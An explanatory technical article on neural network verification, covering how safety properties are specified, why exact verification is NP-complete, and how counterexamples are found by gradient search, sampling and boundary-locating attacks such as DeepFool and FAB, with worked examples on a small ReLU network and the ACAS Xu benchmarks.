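# Finding or ruling out counterexamples to neural network safety properties: boundary search and abstract domains

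## Stating the property and what would violate it

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves or refutes statements about everything a trained network can do on a given set of inputs. It descends from program verification, where a proof covers every run of a program, not only the tested ones. This approach is hard to apply to neural networks because, for most of their tasks, nobody can write down what the correct output is. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that recognising a cat and translating English into Hindi have no mathematical definition, so a proof that a network does either correctly is unrealistic. People can write down partial requirements, for example that a slight change to a photograph should not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network should advise a right turn if another aircraft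 approaches from the left.

Tests alone cannot establish such a requirement, since the inputs form a continuum. Engineers tested one aircraft collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that even this cannot prove a continuous network free of faults. Two lines of work address this limitation. Boundary search looks for a violation by searching for inputs where the network's output changes from acceptable to unacceptable. Abstract-domain methods compute a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every output the network can produce from a set of inputs. If the shape contains no bad output, no input in that set violates the property. Both approaches need an exact statement of the property.

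### The network as a piecewise-linear function

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) writes the output of layer i as z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i). The layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a weight matrix W_i, adds a vector of constants b_i, and applies an activation function σ. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU is active when its input is 0 or more, and outputs that input unchanged. When its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0.

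Both behaviours of a ReLU are linear, so once we know which ReLUs are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant throughout a flat-sided region of the input space. These pieces join continuously, but the slope can change where a ReLU switches. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, which causes most of the difficulty in this field.

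A network small enough to solve by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of two ReLUs, and one output:

m(x) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Here c is an arbitrary constant. The creases are the two diagonals of the input square, which divide it into four triangles with a different linear formula on each.

| Triangle | Where | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | m(x) |
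|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 | active | active | c − 2·x1 |
| Top | −x2 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | active | inactive | c − x1 − x2 |
| Bottom | x2 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2 | inactive | active | c − x1 + x2 |
| Left | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | inactive | inactive | c |

### Specification, margin and counterexample

A specification is a set of allowed inputs together with a condition that the network's output must meet on all of them. Liu and colleagues write it as an implication that if x lies in the set X, then f(x) lies in the set Y. The output condition is easier to work with as a single number, the margin, which is at least 0 when the condition holds and negative when it fails. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, using a function that maps the output vector to a real number.

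A counterexample is an allowed input for which the real network produces a negative margin. An input outside the allowed set does not count, however bad the output, and neither does a point where only an approximation of the network gives a negative margin.

The small network's output is already the margin m(x), and the property is that m(x) is at least 0 on the whole square. From the table, the two ReLU terms add up to 2·x1 in the right triangle, x1 + x2 in the top one, x1 − x2 in the bottom one and 0 in the left one. Neither coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the sum is at most 2. It equals 2 along the entire right edge of the square, where x1 = 1. The smallest margin is therefore c − 2, and the property holds exactly when c is at least 2.

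With c = 1.4 the property fails. At the point (1, 0) each ReLU outputs 1, so the margin is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 and (1, 0) is a counterexample. At (0.5, 0) the margin is 0.4, which satisfies the property. Whether the property holds for c = 2 depends on whether a margin of 0 is allowed, because the margin reaches 0 along the right edge but never goes below it. Ren and colleagues require a margin strictly above 0 and would count that network as a failure.

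### Local robustness of a classifier

Robustness is the property that researchers have studied most, and its local form is the usual one. Take an input x0, such as a photograph, to which the network assigns the label i*, and a small distance ε. The allowed inputs are all x within ε of x0. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), which makes the allowed set a box centred on x0. The condition is that the score for i* stays above the score for every other label, so the margin is the smallest of the leads:

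margin = min over all j ≠ i* of (y_i* − y_j)

If a network gives three labels scores of 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0, and the label to preserve is the one with 5.0, the margin is 0.5. A counterexample is an input in the box for which any other label scores higher than the label to preserve.

A proof of local robustness covers one box around one input x0, and it doesn't show whether the label at x0 is correct. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which compares every pair of nearby inputs using two copies of the network. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small box, and they could do this only for small networks.

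### Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the lowest score marks the best one.

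Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks, which have served as test problems ever since. The allowed inputs of property 2 describe a distant and much slower intruder:

- the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, about 17 kilometres;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second;
- both angles are free to take any value from −π to π.

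The condition on the output is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores. Because low scores are good, this means that clear of conflict must not come out as the worst possible advice. With y_COC for its score, the margin is

margin = max(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR) − y_COC

where the four other letters pairs stand for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The margin is negative only if clear of conflict scores higher than all four alternatives at once. Robustness has a minimum in this place, so a single rival suffices to break it.

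The requirement is modest, since clear of conflict may rank second worst and still pass. Katz and colleagues nevertheless found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the paper reports that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network violates the specification as written, but not necessarily that the aircraft would be in danger. For property 2, the fault lay at least partly in the specification.

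Versions of property 2 differ in which networks they cover and in the sign of the scores. Katz and colleagues applied it only to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than clear of conflict, while the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, applies it to all 45. A guide from the software company MathWorks, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, multiplies every score by −1, so the highest score marks the best advisory and property 2 requires that the score for clear of conflict not be the lowest.

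The same guide gives the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). With it, a few extra ReLU layers at the end of the network can compute the highest of the four rival scores, and a minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. The margin of either property is then the output of a slightly larger ReLU network, and the task, as in the small example, is to show that one number stays at or above 0 on a given input set.

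### Writing the property down for a tool

For some years each verification tool had its own input format. *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common language, VNN-LIB, to make it easier to share benchmarks and reproduce results. VNN-COMP had already adopted an early version. The network itself is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a widely used exchange format.

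A VNN-LIB file describes the violation and not the desired behaviour. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, put the rule plainly: tools interpret the specifications as definitions of counterexamples. In version 2.0 of the language, after a line with the version number, the small network's property looks like this:

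```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (<  Y[0]  0.0))
```

The first four assertions describe the square, and the last one describes a negative margin. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the meaning of such a file as the question of whether some input makes all the assertions true. If one does, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the property is violated, though newcomers tend to assume that SAT means the property holds. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

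The contrast between the two margins reappears here. For property 2, the file lists four assertions, one for each advisory that "clear of conflict" must outscore, and all four have to be true. For robustness, the file joins the rivals with "or", since any of them may win. The comparison sign can also change the answer. If the last line above used `<=` instead of `<`, then at c = 2 every point on the right edge of the square would satisfy the query, and a tool would correctly report a violation, whereas with `<` it would prove the property.

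According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, which led tool builders to implement incompatible variants, and no way to state what kind of numbers the solver should assume. Deployed networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step, but many solvers reason as if the network used exact real numbers. The type `real` in the query above explicitly allows this, though rounding may make the result wrong for the deployed network. A type such as `float32` requires the solver to reason about the machine's floating-point arithmetic.

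### What a tool can answer, and why exact answers are expensive

Falsification is the search for a counterexample. A counterexample proves that the property is violated, but a search that finds none doesn't settle whether the property holds, because it may have missed one. Verification means proving that no counterexample exists or producing one. A verification tool returns one of three answers, which VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance* documentation labels violated, holds and unknown.

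A method is sound if it never declares a violated property proven. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is harder, because a complete method must always reach an answer if it has enough time. Liu and colleagues require a complete method never to return "unknown" and to report a violation only where there is one. Methods that enclose the outputs in a simple shape are sound but usually incomplete on their own, because the shape may include bad outputs that the network never produces. Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate.

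Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. This means that a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with this feature can be translated into this one. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no complete method can solve every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network.

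The certificate is a list of which ReLUs are active. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and finding an input that meets all the constraints is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had earlier proposed using the violating input itself as the certificate, but did not show that it can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's argument also implies this bound.

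For the other half, they repair a translation from 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x is 1 − x. A clause with entries p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 when at least one is 1. The n clause values add up to n exactly when every clause is true, so a network that outputs this sum can reach n only if the 3SAT problem has a solution.

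The proof must also restrict each input to 0 or 1, and the original version does this incorrectly. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) and required its value to be between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, so it is allowed. Requiring a value of exactly ε would fix the error, since with a small ε, 0 and 1 are the only inputs between 0 and 1 inclusive that give that value.

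Sälzer and Lange then show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. The small example has this shape, but it is easy because its two ReLUs give only four cases. In general, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. An ACAS Xu network has 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. These are worst-case figures, and Katz and colleagues observed that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice.

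Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample. But no known method of certifying that there are no counterexamples always gives a short certificate, and a proof may have to work through an enormous number of cases.

### Four things called a boundary

Papers use the word "boundary" for objects in different places, and the small network with c = 1.4 has an example of each.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes, where the margin is 0. In the right triangle of the square, where |x2| is at most x1, the margin is 1.4 − 2·x1, so the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0.7 from (0.7, −0.7) to (0.7, 0.7). Beyond those corners it follows x1 + |x2| = 1.4 to the points (0.4, 1) and (0.4, −1). Every input to the right of the boundary is a counterexample, including (0.5, 0.95), where the margin is −0.05. The counterexamples cover an area of 0.69 out of 4,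 about 17 percent of the square. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, tie the effectiveness of any automated checker to how accurately it can estimate this boundary, and they note that the number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

For a robustness property, the verdict changes where the classifier's label changes, but for other properties it can change elsewhere. For example, an ACAS Xu network changes its advice where two advisories tie for the lowest score, while the verdict on property 2 changes where the clear-of-conflict advisory ties for the highest.

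The specification fixes the edge of the unsafe set in the output space before any network is trained. In the small example, the unsafe outputs are the negative numbers and the edge is the single point 0. For property 2, the edge is a creased surface in the five-dimensional space of scores, where the clear-of-conflict score equals the highest of the other four. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that the network maps to this edge.

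The edge of the input set is where the allowed inputs stop, such as the perimeter of the square or the faces of the box in a robustness problem. The decision boundary above meets the square's perimeter at (0.4, 1) and (0.4, −1), and the worst violations are on the square's right edge. Other networks have their worst point in the interior. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, is smallest at 0, in the middle of the interval from −1 to 1.

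Ren and colleagues' verdict boundary is a list of depths in a branch-and-bound tree, so it belongs to neither space. Branch and bound produces the tree by splitting a problem into subproblems and trying to prove each of them. For each path down the tree, the verdict boundary records the depth at which the subproblems change from unproven to proven. If the small network's tree splits on one ReLU and then on the other, it has four paths, one to each triangle. In the left triangle the margin is 1.4 throughout, so a proof succeeds at depth 2. It cannot succeed at depth 1, where the subproblem still contains the top or the bottom triangle and its violations. The paths to the other three triangles never reach a proof, and Ren and colleagues assign each such path the number of ReLUs plus one, which is 3. The verdict boundary is therefore (3, 3, 3, 2). On harder problems, tighter bounds on the subproblems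 can change the verdict boundary but not the decision boundary, which is determined by the network's weights.

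## Searching directly for a violation

To find a counterexample, the search minimises the margin over the allowed inputs and stops at the first input where the margin is negative. It doesn't have to find the lowest margin. In the small network with c = 1.4, the lowest margin is −0.6, but an allowed input with a margin of −0.01 is also a counterexample.

### Turning a property into a function to minimise

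If the violation is a single inequality g(x) < 0, the function to minimise is g. If a violation requires several inequalities g_1(x) < 0, …, g_k(x) < 0 at once, the function to minimise is the maximum of g_1, …, g_k, which is negative only when all of them are. If any one inequality is enough, it is their minimum. The margin is therefore a maximum for ACAS Xu property 2 and a minimum for robustness.

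Longer formulas combine these rules from the inside out. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. If the predicted probability of collision P is at most 0.1, the steering angle S must lie between −5 and 5 degrees. A violation needs a low P together with an angle outside the range on either side, so the function is

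L(x) = max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S))

At P = 0.05 and S = 3, L is 2, because the angle is 2 degrees short of a violation. The two terms have different units, so the maximum will usually be the angle term, and a shortfall of a few hundredths in the probability will not affect L. Dividing each term by its typical range corrects this without changing the sign of L.

Some papers write down the violation and others the condition to prove, so readers can easily mix up the maximum and minimum. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write down the condition to prove rather than the violation. An "or" then becomes a maximum, because the condition holds if the largest term is positive. The function is the same in both conventions, since the opposite of "at least one term is positive" is "no term is positive".

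### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to minimise such a function is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient, which lists the slope of the margin in each input coordinate. The procedure for a box of allowed inputs is as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the box.
2. Run the network and compute the margin. If it is negative, stop and return the point.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
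4. Move each coordinate by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers the margin, and leave it alone if its slope is 0.
5. If a coordinate has left its allowed range, set it to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the step limit, then restart from a new random point.

In the small network with c = 1.4, a search with η = 0.25 starts at (0.3, 0.1), where the margin is 0.8. The margin in this region is 1.4 − 2·x1, so each step changes only x1. The next points are (0.55, 0.1), with margin 0.3, and (0.8, 0.1), with margin −0.2, which is a counterexample. A second search starts at (0.1, 0.4) in the top triangle, where increasing either coordinate lowers the margin. Two steps lead to (0.6, 0.9), and the margin falls from 0.9 to −0.1.

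The step size matters more when the violation lies in the interior. Suppose the margin is |x| − 0.05 for x between −1 and 1, so only inputs within 0.05 of 0 are counterexamples. From x = 0.3 with η = 0.2, the search goes to 0.1, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 without ever landing on a counterexample. If it halves the step once it reaches 0.1, the next point is 0. If the step is too small, the search reaches its step limit before it reaches the violation.

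An attack on a classifier can increase the training loss, usually cross-entropy, instead of lowering the margin, but cross-entropy flattens out when the network is confident. If one of two labels leads by 20, the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, while the slope of the margin is 1. Fixed-size steps depend only on the sign of the slope, but rounding can turn a slope this small into exactly 0.

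The gradient of a maximum depends only on the largest term. If four terms are 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, a step that lowers the first may raise the second. An alternative is to sum the positive terms, here 0.5, so that every unmet inequality contributes to the gradient.

Restarts account for most of PGD's computation. The VNN-COMP report by Kaulen and colleagues describes a benchmark of small vision transformers in which each pixel value may change by 1/255. Its builders ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, which allows up to 100,000 gradient computations per image, and removed every image on which the attack succeeded. For another benchmark, on power-grid control, the builders adjusted the size of the input change and the violation threshold according to whether PGD easily found a violation. PGD finds few violations on these benchmarks because the builders used its results to choose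 the problems, so its low success rate there is little evidence of how well it works on ordinary problems.

### Flat regions and failed searches

In the left triangle of the small network, where x1 is below −|x2|, both ReLUs are inactive and the margin is 1.4 everywhere. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD started there never moves, regardless of the number or size of its steps.

This triangle covers a quarter of the square, so a random start has a 1/4 probability of never moving. From anywhere else in the square, a search with η = 0.25 reaches a counterexample in at most six steps. The probability that five independent starts all fail is therefore (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024, or about 0.001. Restarts are less effective when the flat region is larger. If it covered 99 percent of the square, five starts would all fail about 95 percent of the time.

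A failed search returns "no counterexample found" whether or not the property holds. Every PGD run fails on the small network with c = 2.5, where the property holds, but an unlucky set of five runs can also fail with c = 1.4, where it doesn't. The log can at least show how a run failed. If the gradient was zero at the start, the run examined only one point and gives almost no evidence that the property holds, whereas a run that moved for 100 steps at least followed the gradient toward smaller margins.

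If counterexamples fill a share p of the input set, N independent, uniformly random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. For a share of 0.3 percent or more, 1,000 samples all miss with a probability of at most 5 percent. Smaller shares are more likely to be missed. With c = 1.999, the small network violates its property on only 0.025 percent of the square, and 1,000 samples miss the violation 78 percent of the time. PGD finds it from any start outside the left triangle because it pushes x1 to the right edge.

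### Property-directed testing

In 2021 most verification tools were slow at finding counterexamples, and researchers looked for searches that needed less computation and worked on more than image robustness. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) presents FFN, a tool that searches without gradients. It uses the property to select one output, then maximises or minimises that output to push the network towards the edge of the unsafe set. For property 2 it maximises the clear-of-conflict score.

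FFN draws random samples from the input box, 30 for each input coordinate, and tests each one against the full property. If none violates it, FFN separates the best samples from the rest. It then picks one coordinate and one of the best samples at random, and tightens the limits of that coordinate to exclude the worse samples. FFN repeats this process on the smaller box until it finds a counterexample, every side of the box is shorter than 10⁻⁶, or 60 seconds have passed.

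The objective is cruder than the margin. A change that raises the clear-of-conflict score by 1 and its strongest rival by 2 counts as progress, although it moves the network away from a violation. Shrinking the box can also discard counterexamples. Suppose the small network's best sample is (0.5, 0.9), with margin 0, and a worse one is (0.6, −0.1), with margin 0.2. If the tool shrinks the box along x1, it moves the upper limit of x1 to a random value between 0.5 and 0.6. If that value is 0.55, the share of counterexamples in the box drops from 17 percent to 0.7 percent, and later rounds search only this smaller box. On this network, a first round of 60 samples would almost certainly find a violation before any cut, but if violations were rarer, the tool could miss them in the first round and then cut them out.

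Das and Mohalik tested FFN on the ACAS Xu networks and compared it with two verifiers, nnenum and Neurify (Wang and colleagues). FFN found a counterexample in every case that nnenum reported as unsafe. On one network, FFN took 0.5 seconds on property 2, compared with 6 for Neurify and 50 for nnenum. On another network, FFN was slower than nnenum, taking 8 seconds to nnenum's 1. FFN found no counterexample to property 1 on any of the 45 networks, but it took nnenum's proofs to establish that none existed.

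The detailed results suggest that the guidance often made little difference. For properties 3 and 4, the first random sample was a counterexample on each of the three unsafe networks. For property 2, the tables list 36 networks on which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. On 19 of them, it needed fewer than 150 samples on average, which is the size of the first batch, drawn before any shrinking. Guidance mattered on the harder networks, one of which took about 70,000 samples on average. The text gives 43 unsafe networks for property 2, but the tables have 43 rows for all properties together, so the text may be giving the total by mistake.

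### Reducing other properties to robustness

Also in 2021, Shriver and colleagues translated properties other than robustness into robustness problems so that the many existing adversarial attacks could be used to search for violations. These attacks, such as PGD, are algorithms that look for small input changes that alter a classifier's label, and they worked only on robustness problems.

The method negates the property and rewrites the result as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. It builds a separate classifier for each alternative by adding layers to both ends of the original network. A layer at the front stretches inputs between 0 and 1 to the allowed ranges. The layers at the end compute

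s = ReLU(v_1) + … + ReLU(v_k)

where v_j is the amount by which the input and output miss the j-th inequality. The new network compares s with a constant 0. If s is positive, it assigns the label "no violation". If s is 0, all the inequalities hold and the label is "violation". An attack that changes the label has therefore found a counterexample to the original property.

The DroNet property gives two alternatives, one for steering too far in each direction. For the alternative where S is below −5, s = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(S + 5). With P = 0.3 and S = −4, s is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. With P = 0.05 and S = −6, s is 0. Because S must be strictly below −5, the method replaces −5 in the formula with the next smaller number the computer can represent.

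Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the new robustness properties hold. The translation requires linear inequalities and doesn't make the search easier. In the small network, s is constant wherever the margin is constant, so a gradient attack still gets stuck in the left triangle.

The experiments compared five attacks and a fuzzer against up to four general-purpose verifiers per benchmark, with a one-hour limit. The fuzzer, TensorFuzz, mutates inputs at random and favours those that produce new behaviour inside the network. Such tools are based on the assumption that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*).

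On 100 problems for DAVE, a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs, the verifiers found 33 violations. The attacks found 82, including those 33, and PGD alone found 73. The verifiers found violations only on the smaller of two versions of DAVE. On the larger one, with about 83,000 neurons, Neurify ran out of memory, while the median time for the attacks rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. On DroNet, PGD found violations of all 10 properties, and none of the verifiers could handle the network's structure.

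No attack was best everywhere. DeepFool, run with its default settings, found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger one. PGD had an advantage because it kept restarting until the time limit, while the other four attacks ran once. The comparison with verifiers is out of date, since current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN handle DroNet's type of structure.

### When sampling beats gradients

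On ACAS Xu, which has 5 inputs, TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks did, but it found none on DAVE. Shriver and colleagues suggest that random mutation can't cover DAVE's 30,000 dimensions. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because TensorFuzz also found violations of all 20 properties of two networks that read handwritten digits from images. These properties applied to every possible image, including random noise, and required the scores of two digits to be closer to each other than to a third. Many images may well violate such a requirement. The success of random search depends on the share of the input set that counterexamples fill, which is often tiny when there are many inputs.

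On the small network with c = 1.4, random search needs 37 samples to bring its chance of finding no counterexample down to about 0.001, the same as five PGD runs. Those five runs take at most 30 gradient steps, and each step takes more computation than a plain run of the network, so the two methods need about the same amount of computation. With c = 1.9, counterexamples fill only 2.6 percent of the square, and random search needs 267 samples while PGD needs at most 40 steps.

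Quasi-random sampling spreads its points evenly, avoiding the clusters and gaps that occur when points are chosen independently. If we divide the square into a 4 by 4 grid and test the centre of each cell, four of the 16 points have x1 = 0.75, and all four are counterexamples at c = 1.4. Sixteen independent random points miss every counterexample about 5 percent of the time. This advantage shrinks as inputs are added, because a grid with four values per coordinate needs 4^n points for n inputs.

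Sampling is therefore a good first choice when there are few inputs, when gradients are close to zero, or when the tool can run the network but not differentiate it. Gradient search works better with many inputs and rare violations, provided the margin's gradient leads towards them.

### What tools do now

Current verifiers usually begin with a quick search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if they don't find one. One example is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Li and colleagues say it typically runs PGD from a large batch of starting points, then computes bounds in a single pass, then uses branch and bound, with further searches inside the subproblems.

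Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe several variations among the 13 tools that took part. NNV, which came fifth, tests a fixed number of simulated inputs before it attempts a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth, runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting. Agate uses a reduction like that of Shriver, its author, but combines all the alternatives in one model and runs an attack and a proof attempt in parallel. It finished last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

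SobolBox, which finished twelfth, is closest to the sampling methods of 2021. It starts with quasi-random points, then uses black-box optimisation to refine the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that this answer is unsound, since the true range may be wider. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, including a report that a property holds when a counterexample exists.

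## Locating the decision boundary and moving along it

A counterexample within ε of an image shows that the classifier is not robust at that ε, but a smaller change might also alter the label. The distance from the image to the nearest input with a different label determines whether the classifier is robust at any given ε. If that distance is 0.6, the classifier is robust at every ε below 0.6 and fails at every ε above it. Methods that look for this minimum distance usually find a point on the decision boundary and then move along the boundary towards the image.

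We can treat the small network with c = 1.4 as a two-label classifier by calling an input safe when its margin is 0 or more and unsafe when its margin is negative.

### Bisection

Bisection starts from one safe and one unsafe input. It runs the network at the midpoint between them, replaces the end that has the same label as the midpoint, and repeats. Between (0, 0), where the margin is 1.4, and (1, 0), where it is −0.6, the search goes as follows:

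| Run | x1 | Margin | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.15 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.025 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | −0.0375 | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

With five runs, bisection brackets the crossing at 0.7 to within 1/32, and with 20 it would bracket it to within about a millionth. The unsafe end of the interval is always a counterexample, so the search should return that end. Bisection uses only the label, so it also works from the flat left triangle, where gradient descent can't move.

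To locate the decision boundary, a tester who has only a safe input must first find an unsafe one. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which attacks classifiers of structured data, does this by trying increasingly large random changes until the label flips. It then bisects between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one.

If the two ends of a segment have different labels, bisection finds a crossing between them, but there may be several, and bisection can't establish whether it
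has found the first. Suppose the inputs along a segment from 0 to 1 are safe up to 0.2, unsafe from 0.2 to 0.3, safe again up to 0.7 and unsafe after that. The first midpoint, 0.5, is safe, so the search discards everything to its left and converges on 0.7. The crossing nearest to 0 is at 0.2, so the search overstates the distance to the boundary by a factor of 3.5.

This can't happen in the small network because its safe set is convex, so a segment between two safe points never leaves it. A segment from a safe point to an unsafe one therefore crosses the boundary exactly once. A segment between two unsafe points can still cross it twice, which checking only the ends would miss. For example, the segment from (0.5, −1) to (0.5, 1) is unsafe at both ends but safe wherever x2 is between −0.9 and 0.9. The safe sets of larger networks generally aren't convex, and testing extra points along a segment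 reduces the risk of missing a crossing but doesn't eliminate that risk.

### Linearised steps

With access to the gradient, a search can jump to the boundary instead of halving an interval. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear around the current input and take the shortest step to the point where this linear version has a margin of 0:

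step = −m(x) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖²

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin and ‖∇m(x)‖ is its Euclidean length. At (0.2, 0) the margin is 1.0 and the gradient is (−2, 0), so the step is −1.0 · (−2, 0) / 4 = (0.5, 0). The step lands on the boundary at (0.7, 0) because it stays inside the right triangle, where the margin is linear. A margin of 0 is not a violation, so DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2 percent, which gives (0.71, 0) with a margin of −0.02. In a larger network the step usually crosses creases where the slope changes, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and steps again until the label changes.

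In the left triangle the gradient is zero, so the formula divides by zero. A small gradient can also make the step too long. With a margin of 1.4 and a slope of 0.001, the step is 1,400 units long in a square 2 units wide.

In a classifier with many labels, the predicted label has a boundary with each other label, and the label with the closest score may not have the nearest boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two labels' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. If a label trails by 0.5 and the gap closes by 0.1 per unit of distance, its boundary is about 5 units away, while a label that trails by 2 has a boundary only about 1 unit away if the gap closes by 2 per unit.

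Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues relate the two-label method to Newton's method for finding roots, and warn that it is greedy and may not converge to the smallest change. In the small network, for example, the point (0.1, 0.4) in the top triangle has a margin of 0.9 and a gradient of (−1, −1). One step leads to (0.55, 0.85), which is on the boundary at a Euclidean distance of 0.636 from the starting point. The nearest boundary point, (0.7, 0.4), is 0.6 away, but it lies beyond a crease, and the gradient at the starting point gives no information about it.

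In the 2015 experiments, DeepFool fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing images by an average of 0.19 percent of their length as vectors. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, needed 4.7 percent. This comparison favours DeepFool because it adapted the change to each image, while the single-step method used one size for the whole dataset, chosen so that 90 percent of the images were misclassified. DeepFool's advantage over an older optimisation method was mostly speed. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepFool's average change was 2.3 percent and the older method's was 2.4 percent, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the older method took more than 50.

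### Staying close to the original input

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) proposed reaching the boundary quickly, then searching along it to reduce the distance to the original input. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) developed a similar idea into a method known as FAB.

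At each step, FAB computes the same linear approximation of the boundary as DeepFool. It then finds the point on that approximate boundary nearest to the current input and the point nearest to the original input. It moves to a weighted average of the two, plus a slight overshoot. When the label changes, FAB goes back a tenth of the way towards the original input and continues from there.

FAB also differs from DeepFool in how it handles the edges of the input set. From (0.1, 0.9) in the small network, the linearised step leads to (0.3, 1.1), which is outside the square. According to Croce and Hein, DeepFool clips such a point to the allowed range. Here that gives (0.3, 1), where the margin is still 0.1. FAB instead finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary that is inside the square. That point is (0.4, 1), where the margin is 0.

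None of this helps from (0.1, 0.4), because (0.55, 0.85) is already the nearest point on its straight stretch of boundary. FAB handles this by restarting from a random point at half the best distance found so far. The possible restart points form a circle of radius 0.318 around (0.1, 0.4), and about 27 percent of that circle lies in the right triangle, where the approximate boundary is the line x1 = 0.7. A restart near (0.4, 0.3) leads in one step to about (0.7, 0.31), at a distance of 0.607, and later steps approach (0.7, 0.4).

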